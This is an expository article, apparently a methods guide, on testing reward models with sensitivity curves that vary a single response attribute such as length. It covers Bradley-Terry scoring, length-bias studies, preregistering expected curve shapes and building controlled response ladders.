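# Testing a reward model with sensitivity curves: how score differences change when one attribute of a response is varied

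## Reward models, reward differences and the sensitivity curve

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among their outputs, because people cannot judge every response that a training run produces. Most reward models are language models whose final layer outputs a score instead of the next word. They range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

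A sensitivity curve tests how a reward model's score depends on a single property of a response, such as length. The tester makes several versions of a response that differ only in that property, scores each one, and repeats this for many prompts. The curve plots the average change in score from a chosen starting point. If the score rises with length even when the added words bring nothing of value, the reward model has a length bias, and a language model trained on its scores will tend to pad its answers.

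### Learning scores from pairs

Few people can say whether an answer deserves a 6.2 or a 7.1, but most can say which of two answers they like better. The training data therefore consist of pairs: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one that a person (or an automated judge) preferred. The standard way to get from such choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking by paired comparison:

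P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x,A) − R(x,B))

Here x is the prompt, R(x,A) is the score of response A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the average of −log σ(R(x,chosen) − R(x,rejected)) over all pairs. Each pair's contribution to the gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(difference). A pair the model already orders correctly by 4 points has a weight of about 0.02, a tie has 0.5, and a pair in the wrong order by 4 points has 0.98. The procedure does not record why a response was chosen, so if the labellers picked the longer response slightly more often than not, for whatever reason, a score that rises with length lowers the loss.

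### What the scores do to a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model toward responses that score well. A penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, the trained model produces response y to prompt x with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model and R is the reward. Dividing this expression for response A by the same expression for response B shows that training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((R(x,A) − R(x,B))/β).

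That factor can be large. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.05 in the main training experiments of *RewardBench 2*. At that value, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Training runs may not reach the optimum, but a small unearned advantage is worth finding because it can change the odds this much.

In best-of-N selection, which involves no training, the language model writes N candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with 16 candidates per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the answers it selected. Benchmark accuracy was a less reliable guide to how well a reward model worked in training. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with middling and high benchmark scores produced about equally good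 language models, and some of the top scorers did badly because they and the language model being trained came from different base models.

### Why only differences within one prompt count

Take a reward model R and add to every score some quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone: 1,000 points for every prompt about cooking, say, and minus 3 for every prompt about tax. For any two responses to the same prompt,

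[R(x,A) + f(x)] − [R(x,B) + f(x)] = R(x,A) − R(x,B)

Adding a quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change the difference between the scores of two responses to that prompt. Every Bradley-Terry probability therefore stays the same, as does the training loss, so no amount of this kind of preference data can identify a model's f(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in reinforcement learning, two reward functions that differ only by some f(x) lead to the same optimal language model. Best-of-N selection is also unaffected, because the scores of all the candidates for a prompt shift by the same amount.

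The reward difference is the score of response A minus the score of response B to the same prompt, and it can be estimated from preference data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that this difference equals σ⁻¹ of the probability that people choose A over B, which can be estimated from their choices if the way the data was collected does not distort them. However, scores of 4.2 for a poem and 3.1 for a piece of code do not show that the poem is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about data sets that compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code.

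The argument has some force within a single prompt too. According to *ResponseRank*, scores can be meaningfully compared only between responses, or features of responses, that are connected by similar training comparisons. A reward model trained only on responses under 500 words will still score a 5,000-word answer, but that score is an extrapolation. The size of a score difference also calls for some caution, because most training pairs carry only a yes-or-no label. A model could in principle keep improving its fit to these labels by increasing its score differences without limit. The differences stay finite mainly because the network is smooth, so a gap of 1 in one reward model need not mean the same as a gap of 1 in another.

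### The definition of the curve

The property that the tester varies is the controlled attribute, and each setting of it is a level. The set of versions of one response at the different levels is a response ladder, and one level serves as the reference level. For prompt i and level l, the reward difference is

D_i(l) = R(x_i, y_i,l) − R(x_i, y_i,ref)

where y_i,l is the version of the response to prompt x_i at level l, and y_i,ref is the version at the reference level. The sensitivity curve is the mean of these differences over n prompts:

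S(l) = (1/n) · Σ D_i(l)

The curve is zero at the reference level by definition. Each subtraction takes place within one prompt, so f(x) cancels before averaging. Averaging the raw scores at each level and then subtracting gives the same result if every prompt has a version at every level. If some ladders have gaps, the results differ because the unknown f(x) of the missing prompts no longer cancels and stays in the curve.

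The literature on reward models has no settled name for this plot. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the two-level case as the expected change in reward when an attribute switches from absent to present and all else stays the same. It calls this an average treatment effect. The curve extends that definition to any number of levels. In robust statistics, "sensitivity curve" instead means the change in an estimate when one observation is added or left out. *RIF Regression via Sensitivity Curves* (Alejo, Montes-Rojas and Sosa-Escudero, 2021) traces that usage to John Tukey's work of 1977.

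A small example with invented scores shows what the extra levels buy. The controlled attribute is length, and the reference level is 100 words.

| Prompt | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words | 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Poem | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Explanation of code | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **S(l)** | **0** | **0.5** | **0.7** | **0.5** |

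The tax answers have much higher raw scores than the poems, but this gap is not meaningful. The curve rises quickly, peaks at 400 words and then falls. A straight line fitted to its four points has a slope of about +0.05 per 100 words. That is a tenth of the actual gain between 100 and 200 words, and it has the wrong sign between 400 and 800, where the curve drops by 0.05 per 100 words. The win rate, the share of prompts on which the longer version outscores the reference, also misses this shape, because it is 100% at 200, 400 and 800 words. A tester who compared only 200 words with 800 would find an average difference of exactly zero and might conclude that length has no effect.

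Summarizing a sensitivity curve with a single number hides its shape, including any peak. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a reason to expect peaks, which is that responses should be neither too short nor too long, and the best degree of conciseness differs between, say, a summary and a piece of creative writing. A single number also hides saturation, where the score climbs and then levels off. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible function to the relation between length and reward. They found that reward rose steeply and almost linearly for short responses, flattened for longer ones and, in some cases, declined slightly for the longest. They used ordinary responses rather than response ladders, so differences in content may account for part of that shape. Still, a correction that subtracts a fixed amount per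 word, as some earlier repairs did, cannot match this curve.

When a tester varies the number of spelling mistakes, the curve might have a threshold, where the first mistake doesn't change the score but the third lowers it a great deal. An average penalty per mistake would misstate both effects. A curve for length is asymmetric when the reference level lies in the middle of the range and shortening a response lowers the score more than lengthening it raises the score. Reber and colleagues also distinguish an attribute's effect on responses that already have it from its effect on responses that lack it, and the two can differ substantially for the same reward model.

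### From scatter plots to controlled variation

Much of the interest in measuring reward models this way comes from the relationship between reward and response length. In 2023 two groups showed that reward rises with length in the ordinary outputs of language models. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference data, scored 4,000 such outputs with it, and found a strong correlation between score and length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three data sets and measured the correlation between length and reward across eight outputs to the same prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT (long-form question answering), 0.55 for Stack (technical questions) and 0.67 for RLCD (synthetic dialogue).

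The preference labels behind these models favored longer responses only modestly, but the effect on training was large. A rule that always picks the longer response would have agreed with 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average output length from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. When Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into bins of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores within bins, and nearly all the rest came from the move to longer answers. On Stack, 53% of the gain came from better scores within bins. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, and simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds a rank correlation with length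 of 0.369 for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI.

We cannot tell from this correlation how much of the effect is bias. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One answer says to rinse it in cold water. Another, four times as long, says to blot the stain without rubbing, to use cold water because heat sets the colour, and to keep bleach away from wool. The second answer scores higher, but it is both longer and better, and the two scores do not show how much of its lead comes from its length and how much from the extra advice. More pairs like this would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not separate the two effects. Comparing outputs within a prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did, removes f(x) but does not solve this problem, and they acknowledge that longer outputs may be more informative.

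In the notation of Reber and colleagues, the scatter plot estimates E[R | long] − E[R | short], where the long and short responses are different texts that differ in many ways. The controlled quantity is E[R(X, Y(long)) − R(X, Y(short))], where Y(long) and Y(short) are two versions of the same text. To show how much the two quantities can differ, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a film review is, so length should have almost no effect on its score. They drew samples of 9,374 reviews, increasing the share of long reviews that were positive from one sample to the next. The simple comparison of long with short reviews changed strongly across the samples, although the classifier stayed the same, while the controlled estimate remained near zero.

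On real reward models, too, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the controlled one, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple method. One set of models and data sets is too little evidence for that conclusion, but the results do show that a correlation of 0.72 doesn't measure how much the extra words alone raise the reward. The correlation still describes which of a language model's actual outputs score well, which matters to anyone about to train on those scores.

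Later work has moved toward controlled pairs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of responses that separate content quality from verbosity, and use them to train length bias out of a reward model. It is difficult to write versions that differ only in the intended attribute. Another language model usually writes them, and it tends to tidy spelling and shift the tone while it changes the length. Reber and colleagues offset this side effect by rewriting each response twice.

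## Deciding what curve a correct reward model should produce

A sensitivity curve describes how a reward model behaves. To judge whether that behavior is a fault, the tester also needs an expected curve, which is the curve a correct reward model would produce from the same response ladders. The tester has to write down the expected curve before scoring any responses, because it is easy to find a plausible explanation for almost any curve after seeing it.

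A length curve that rises steeply, flattens and then dips can be interpreted as bias or as a response to real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve like this and treated it as bias to remove. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found a similar shape when GPT-4 wrote answers in five length ranges and then judged them against its own ordinary answers. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the comparisons, those averaging 708 words won 71%, and those averaging 913 words won 67%. Hu and colleagues attributed the rise to extra information and the dip to problems such as lost consistency in very long answers. Both accounts may be right about their own data, but we can't tell from the shape alone which one applies, and a tester who sees the curve first can pick whichever suits the model.

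The usual remedy is preregistration, which means stating the hypothesis, measurements and analysis before collecting data. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, recommend it for language technology, where they found it very rare. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that hindsight bias can lead even honest researchers to fit a hypothesis to their results without noticing.

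*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) examines how far a tester can shift a result measured by a language model, using two tasks with no real effect to find. One task used models to detect AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other used them to judge which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, although nobody had tried to change what the participants ate. By varying only the prompt, batching and sampling settings, Thomas and colleagues could often move the answer at least 3 percentage points away from the truth. On the next model released, 73.9% of these false results disappeared in the first task and 72.7% in the second. They therefore propose registering the plan and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

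Someone testing a reward model has to make similar choices, such as which attribute levels, prompts and rewriting model to use. A dated plan also proves little if the reward model is already public, since anyone can score a few hundred responses with it in private before writing the plan. It is safer to use older reward models to decide what curve to expect, then test one that nobody on the team has used to score responses, or at least to test on new prompts.

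A prediction can be specific about the curve's shape. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, preregistered the prediction that more than half of its test cases would show a strictly monotonic response to dose, and that this would hold in all nine training conditions.

### The main shapes

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models. Its invariance tests make changes to the input that should not affect the output, and its directional expectation tests make changes that should move the output in a known direction. The conditions below extend these ideas to a curve with several levels. The tolerance τ is the largest reward difference that still counts as no effect, and m is the smallest that counts as the expected effect. The section on judging the measured shape explains how to choose τ.

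| Expected shape | Condition on S(l) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | −τ ≤ S(l) ≤ τ at every level | Padding that adds nothing |
| Rising, then flat | S(l) rises to at least m at some level l*, then stays within τ of S(l*) | Useful detail, with the barest answer as reference |
| Falling | S(l) falls at every step and ends at −m or lower | Number of factual errors, with none as reference |
| Step | S(l) stays within τ of zero up to the limit, then is −m or lower | A prompt that asks for at most 200 words |
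| Peak | S(l) is highest at l* and falls on both sides of it | A prompt that asks for about 200 words |
| Dependent on prompt type | A separate condition on S(l) for each type | Length in quick factual questions and in tutorials |

*EST-PRM* (2026) gives the clearest argument for a flat curve. It tests process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning steps. Each edit changes the wording of a chain but preserves its final answer and its correctness, so correctness cannot justify a change in score. *Penalizing Length* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that estimate translation quality. It defines length bias as the average score at a given length minus the true quality, and compares translations of equal quality, so an unbiased model would produce a flat line.

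A flat curve rules out falls in score as well as rises. *One Bias After Another* found that several recent reward models penalise verbosity, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. A tester might reasonably think that padding should lower the score, since it wastes the reader's time. The right condition is then one-sided, S(l) ≤ τ, which allows any fall but no rise above τ. The tester has to choose between the two conditions before measuring, because a curve that falls to −0.5 fails the flat condition but passes the one-sided one.

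In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a pass-or-fail rule for curves that should fall. They added errors to clean text and counted a metric as failing if it did not score the damaged texts below the originals. The rule extends to degrees of damage: a text with 20% cut off should score below one with 10% cut off. Several widely used metrics failed the truncation test.

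However, checking only the direction of the curve is a lenient test. *CTest-Metric* (2026) added errors to CT scan reports and measured how far automatic quality scores fell. The GREEN score fell by 0.08, 0.13 and 0.61 at three increasing levels of error, while BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, fell by only 0.02 at the highest level. BERTScore moved in the right direction but would be nearly useless for catching mistakes in a medical report. The condition in the table therefore includes a minimum total drop m.

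The plan should also specify where in the response the errors go. Tianxing He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones and scored the result with MAUVE, a metric that compares a set of generated texts with human-written ones. With features from GPT-2, the score fell by 1.3% when the random tokens were at the start and by 99.4% when they were at the end.

Steps are easiest to find in rewards that people write by hand. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives any response over the maximum length a reward of −1 and treats it as a worse failure than a wrong answer. To detect a step, a ladder needs levels just below and just above the limit. If the limit were 200 words and the levels were 100 and 400, the tester could not tell a step from a gentle slope. A later section covers whether learned reward models follow explicit length instructions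 in practice.

*DeepCompress* (2025) uses a hand-written length reward that favors longer reasoning on hard questions and shorter reasoning on simple ones. Suppose a learned reward model did the same, with S(400) at +0.6 for hard questions and −0.6 for simple ones. A curve averaged over equal numbers of both would pass a test for flatness, even though length strongly affects the score on every prompt.

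The shape can also depend on the response. According to *One Bias After Another*, a competent reward model should rank answers in this order, from highest to lowest: right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. Hedging, or expressing doubt, should therefore lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. If a tester pools right and wrong answers, these effects could cancel out, and a correct model could produce the same flat curve as a model that ignores hedging.

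### Why length is the hard case

The expected curve for factual errors is hardly controversial. Length is different because a response can grow in two ways, by saying the same thing in more words or by saying more. Researchers on search engines met this problem in the 1990s, when Stephen Robertson and Steve Walker distinguished verbosity from scope. Na (2015), in *Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval*, writes the length of a document as the product of the two:

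length = verbosity × scope

Na argues that a correction based on length alone penalises wordy documents too little and broad documents too much. The distinction between wordiness and breadth also matters for response ladders. If one ladder goes from 100 to 400 words by repetition and another does so by adding relevant facts, their word counts match at every level, but a correct reward model should produce different curves for them. Length is therefore usable as a controlled attribute only once the tester has specified what the extra words contain.

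Hu and colleagues divide the quality of a language model's answer in a similar way. They assume that it is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass, which they measure by conditional entropy, generally grows with length. They tested this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons.

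The first experiment changed desirability and kept the measured information about constant. GPT-4 wrote answers that were deliberately biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of trivia, and all won far less than half of their comparisons with the ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times in a row, which triples the length without adding information, also brought the win rate below 50%. The tripled answers did significantly better when the much smaller Llama3-8B was the judge, so the penalty for repetition depends on the judge.

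In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the amount of information by asking GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons with the ordinary answers, and the concise ones won 16.0%. When twenty-five people who worked with language models judged the same material, the win rates were 61.6% and 10.8%. Hu and colleagues then replaced the reference answers with ones in the same length range as the answer under test. The win rates from human judges changed to 56.0% for detailed answers and 29.6% for concise ones, roughly halving the gap.

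These results support different expectations for padding and for detail, but they give less support to the theory itself. Hu and colleagues did not measure desirability independently of the judges' choices, so they can attribute any unexplained drop in the win rate to lower desirability, as they do for the dip at 913 words. Asking for detail may also change an answer's organisation or accuracy along with its information content.

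### A reward model that weights length by prompt

If the proper role of length varies from prompt to prompt, a reward model could learn that role. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built one called ALBM, for adaptive length bias mitigation. It has a shared language model with three outputs, and the final score is

R(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x) · ℓ(x,y)

The quality score q and the length score ℓ both depend on the prompt x and the response y, while the weight p depends only on the prompt. During training, one penalty pushes q's correlation with the number of tokens toward zero and ℓ's correlation with it upward. Another penalty keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal, so that they use different features of the text. The ordinary preference loss then trains p to reflect how much length should count for each prompt.

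Bu and colleagues compared ALBM on the WebGPT data with a standard reward model and two earlier methods for reducing length bias. One balances the training pairs by length, and the other, ODIN, learns a separate length score and discards it.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when they chose the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
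| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues label the last two columns "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive", but they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by anything in the prompt. A model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on the "length-sensitive" pairs. The columns show how strongly each model favors long answers, but they cannot show that the "length-sensitive" prompts called for length.

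Accuracy is better evidence, but the results are mixed. ALBM was more accurate than both repairs in every setting that Bu and colleagues report. It also beat the standard reward model on WebGPT and on a set of general dialogues, but it was less accurate than the standard model on technical questions (59.1% against 60.7%) and when built on either of two other base models. In the reinforcement learning test, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the language model trained with ALBM in 37% of cases and those of the one trained with the standard reward model in 28%. The ALBM answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261.

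The weight p(x) in ALBM is useful for deciding the expected curve because it amounts to a different slope for each prompt. But ℓ depends on the number of tokens, regardless of their content, so padding could still raise the score on a prompt with a high weight. ALBM may therefore separate prompts that merit long answers from those that don't and still fail a test of whether the score stays flat as padding is added.

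### Should length count at all?

Many methods for correcting reward models are based on the view that the score should not depend on length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, treats the number of characters in a response as a measure of bias, as it does the number of exclamation marks. One reason for this view is that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in the training data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes.

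Zhao and colleagues use the same fact to answer the objection that their repair lowers accuracy. In their test data, people chose the longer response in 58% of pairs, and a model that ranked by length alone would get all of those pairs right. A successful repair should therefore lose some accuracy on them. Because training amplifies small advantages in the score, even a partly deserved reward for length encourages padding.

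Bu and colleagues reply that length is part of what people want, and that the right amount varies with the question. As evidence, they report that accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with one of the two earlier repairs and 57.9% with the other, both of which suppressed length uniformly. On this view, a model whose scores have no correlation with length no longer rewards tutorials for covering their subject. Hu and colleagues agree that length is a surface feature, and attribute the value of longer answers to the information they usually contain.

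Much of this dispute goes away once it is clear which responses each side means. Across ordinary responses, a correct reward model should often score longer ones higher because they often contain more, so zero correlation between length and reward is the wrong target. But it should not favor the longer of two versions of a response that differ only in padding. *One Bias After Another* states its target in this second form, requiring that length make no difference to the reward when the correctness of the answer stays the same, rather than that the reward be neutral about length globally. A sensitivity curve can test this requirement.

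One remaining disagreement is over what to do if people reliably prefer the longer of two answers with identical content, perhaps because it looks more thorough. ALBM would learn that preference, and Zhao and colleagues would remove it. Whether a reward model should serve or correct such a preference is a decision about what the model is for, and we can't settle it by collecting more data about the model's scores. People also sometimes prefer the shorter answer. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which a language model wrote some 600 words when asked whether a tweet was offensive. Human judges preferred a much shorter answer, while GPT-4 preferred the long one.

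### Where the expected curve comes from

The strongest basis for deciding the curve is a logical requirement. If a reward model is supposed to score correctness alone, and an edit leaves correctness unchanged, the curve must be flat, regardless of which version people prefer. But most reward models are supposed to reflect overall quality, and an edit that preserves correctness may still make a response clearer or duller. Logic also rarely determines how large a score difference should be. It requires that an answer with three factual errors score lower than an otherwise identical answer with one, but not by how much.

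A written specification can settle questions that logic leaves open, such as word limits, tone or when to refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from target rankings of different kinds of response and counts how often the reward ranks a non-ideal response above the ideal one, before any reinforcement learning. A specification justifies a ranking and lets the tester say that the model departs from a stated policy, but it can't show that the policy is good. It may also favour long responses even if it never mentions length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case of training with written rubrics in which criteria that reward the presence of some content carried 90.2% of the weight, and responses met more of those criteria as they got longer.

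Human judgements can provide the size of reward differences as well as the ranking of answers, because the Bradley-Terry model converts a win rate p into a reward difference, ln(p/(1 − p)). The human win rates of Hu and colleagues give differences from the ordinary answer of about −2.1 for concise answers and +0.5 for detailed ones. They also scored the three kinds of answer with ten reward models. All ten ranked detailed above ordinary and ordinary above concise, and the average differences from the ordinary answer were −2.1 for concise answers and +0.9 for detailed ones.

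Hu and colleagues call this pattern length bias in the reward models, but their own judges produced nearly the same shape. The main difference is that the reward models gave detailed answers more credit than people did, relative to the gap between concise and ordinary answers. This comparison is rough because it averages over ten different scoring scales, and because GPT-4 wrote the answers separately, so the answers differ in more than detail.

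The judgements should come from the same pairs that the reward model scores, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Records collected for another purpose can mislead. Search engine researchers long had statistical evidence that longer documents are more likely to be relevant, but *Revisiting the Relationship between Document Length and Relevance* showed that this evidence was an artefact of test collections in which people had judged only some of the documents. Even judgements on the right pairs can only show whether a reward model agrees with those judges. If the judges mistakenly prefer padded responses, a reward model that makes the same mistake will match a curve based on their choices.

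A workable plan is to use logic, where it applies, to decide when the curve should be flat. The specification can then supply limits and priorities, and human judgments can show the point at which adding useful detail stops helping. The record should include the source of each expected shape, because the source determines how to interpret a mismatch with the reward model's actual curve.

### A template for recording the expectation

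The form below adapts the questions that Thomas et al. and van Miltenburg et al. list for preregistering experiments. Its last line follows *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which fixed bands in advance to separate effects that are only detectable from those large enough to matter. Before the main run, that study also stored a hash of its plan (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). The numbers in the two examples are invented.

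| Field | What to write | Example: padding | Example: useful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The property, its unit, and what the change consists of | Words in sentences that repeat the answer | Correct and relevant steps in a set of instructions |
| Range | All levels, with the reference level marked | 100 (reference), 150, 200 and 300 words | 3 (reference), 5, 7, 9 and 12 steps |
| Prompt types | A rule that another person could apply, with a separate form for each type that has its own shape | Factual questions with one answer and no length instruction | How-to questions that an expert can answer fully in seven steps |
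| Shape | The condition on S(l) and its source | Flat, from a written rule that repetition earns nothing | Rising to 7 steps, then flat, from human judgements on the same pairs |
| Tolerance | τ, and m where the curve should move | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.1, m = 0.5 |

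## Building response pairs that differ in one attribute

After recording the expected curve, the tester chooses the prompts, decides how to measure the attribute, sets the levels, writes the ladders, checks them, and discards the ones that fail. Most published studies compare only two versions of each response. There is no established standard for spacing several levels or handling incomplete ladders, so the advice on those two points goes beyond the published work.

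### Prompts, measure and levels

The prompts should resemble those the reward model will be used on, and each must leave room for the attribute to vary. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for five habits of machine-written text and matched the prompts to the habit. For length, list formatting and jargon, it used 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For flattery, it used 100 generated prompts that express an opinion the response can agree with, such as a question implying that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, it used research questions, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

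For a length ladder, the tester should exclude prompts that contain a length instruction, then check that someone could sensibly answer each remaining prompt at every length on the ladder. This check rules out more prompts than one might expect. For example, an 800-word answer about the capital of Peru is bound to be mostly padding or digression.

Length can reasonably be measured in words, tokens or characters. Word counts are the easiest to specify to whoever writes the versions, and they are the same for every reward model. Token counts are closer to what the model processes, but they depend on how each model splits text, so *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) counts tokens with each reward model's own tokenizer. A tester can set the levels in words and also record tokens and characters, because adding formatting marks or replacing short words with long ones can change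 those counts while the word count stays the same.

Other attributes also need a numeric measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counts paragraph breaks and the markers for bold text. Bharadwaj and colleagues record list formatting as a yes-or-no flag, which has only two levels, too few for a curve. Counting the list items would give enough levels to plot one.

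Doubling the length at each step, for example from 50 to 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, covers a wide range with five versions. Fifty extra words double a 50-word answer but are hardly noticeable in an 800-word one, so equal steps would put most of the versions at lengths where each step makes little difference. Real response lengths are also spread out roughly by doubling. When Kim and colleagues divided the responses in a large preference data set into five groups by length, the boundaries were 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. Only 5.6% of the responses were longer than 512 tokens, so a reward model trained on that data would largely be extrapolating at 800 words.

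### Three kinds of longer answer

Suppose the prompt is the question of why people see lightning before they hear thunder. Since the question needs only a short answer, the levels are 15, 30 and 60 words. A ladder made of padding could look like this:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 15 words (reference) | Light travels much faster than sound, so the flash reaches you before the thunder does. |
| 30 words | Light travels much faster than sound, so the flash reaches you before the thunder does. In other words, sound is much slower than light, so the thunder reaches you second. |
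| 60 words | Light travels much faster than sound, so the flash reaches you before the thunder does. In other words, sound is much slower than light, so the thunder reaches you second. The thunder comes after the flash because it travels more slowly. The flash comes before the thunder because it travels more quickly. That is why you see the lightning first. |

Everything after the first sentence repeats it. But the tester could also have reached 30 words by adding a different sentence of the same length:

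| Kind of addition | Second sentence of the 30-word version |
|---|---|
| Padding | In other words, sound is much slower than light, so the thunder reaches you second. |
| Elaboration | Both leave the storm together, but the sound falls further behind with every mile travelled. |
| New fact | Sound takes about five seconds to cover a mile, so counting seconds gives the distance. |

The padding adds no information. The elaboration states a step that the short answer leaves implicit, which some readers need and others don't. With the new fact, the reader can work out how far away the storm is. All three answers have 30 words, so someone who asks only for a "longer" version doesn't know whether they are measuring the curve for padding, elaboration or new facts.

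He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, made a comparison of this kind at several levels. They took 100 prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a preference data set, and appended text amounting to between a quarter and twice the length of the original response. The irrelevant text came from answers to unrelated prompts, the redundant text repeated parts of the response itself, and the new, relevant text came from other answers to the same prompt. Their scorer was not a reward model. It estimates how much new and relevant information a text contains, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. With one of the three embedding models they tried, the score changed as follows:

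| Added text, relative to the original | Irrelevant | Redundant | New and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 1.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 1.860 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.066 | 3.234 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.068 | 5.184 |

Tripling the length of the response roughly doubled the score when the added text was new material, but raised it by less than 2% when the added text was repetition. These curves partly follow from the scorer's formula, which discounts repetition and ignores sentences with too little similarity to the question, so they don't show how reward models behave. The design is still worth copying because it starts from the same responses, adds the same amounts of text and plots a separate curve for each kind of addition.

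Other studies have mixed the kinds together. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe their length edits as adding redundant phrases, but the longer answer in their sample pair adds new information. The short answer lists three benefits of exercise in ten words, and the long one also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. The long answer is also more hedged and more technical, although jargon is another of the five habits they set out to test separately. A reward model that prefers the longer answer might be responding to any of these differences. In *One Bias After Another*, the instruction for making a solution "verbose" calls for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context. It lengthened solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, mostly by elaboration.

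### Ways of making the versions

There are four common ways to produce versions of a response with different lengths. They differ in what they hold fixed and in which attributes other than length they may change.

| Method | What stays fixed | What tends to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Adding filler or repetition by rule | The original text, word for word | Fluency and flow |
| Rewriting with a language model | The main point, usually | Tone, formatting, spelling and small facts |
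| Compressing a long answer | The source of every fact | Detail, examples and qualifications |
| Sampling many answers and matching them | The prompt and the model that wrote them | Almost anything that goes with length |

Rule-based edits are the most predictable. For example, lengthening a response by repeating a sentence can't introduce a new mistake, and anyone can reproduce the edit. But the result may look like a malfunction, so a low score for word-for-word repetition doesn't show how the reward model treats the smoother wordiness that language models produce.

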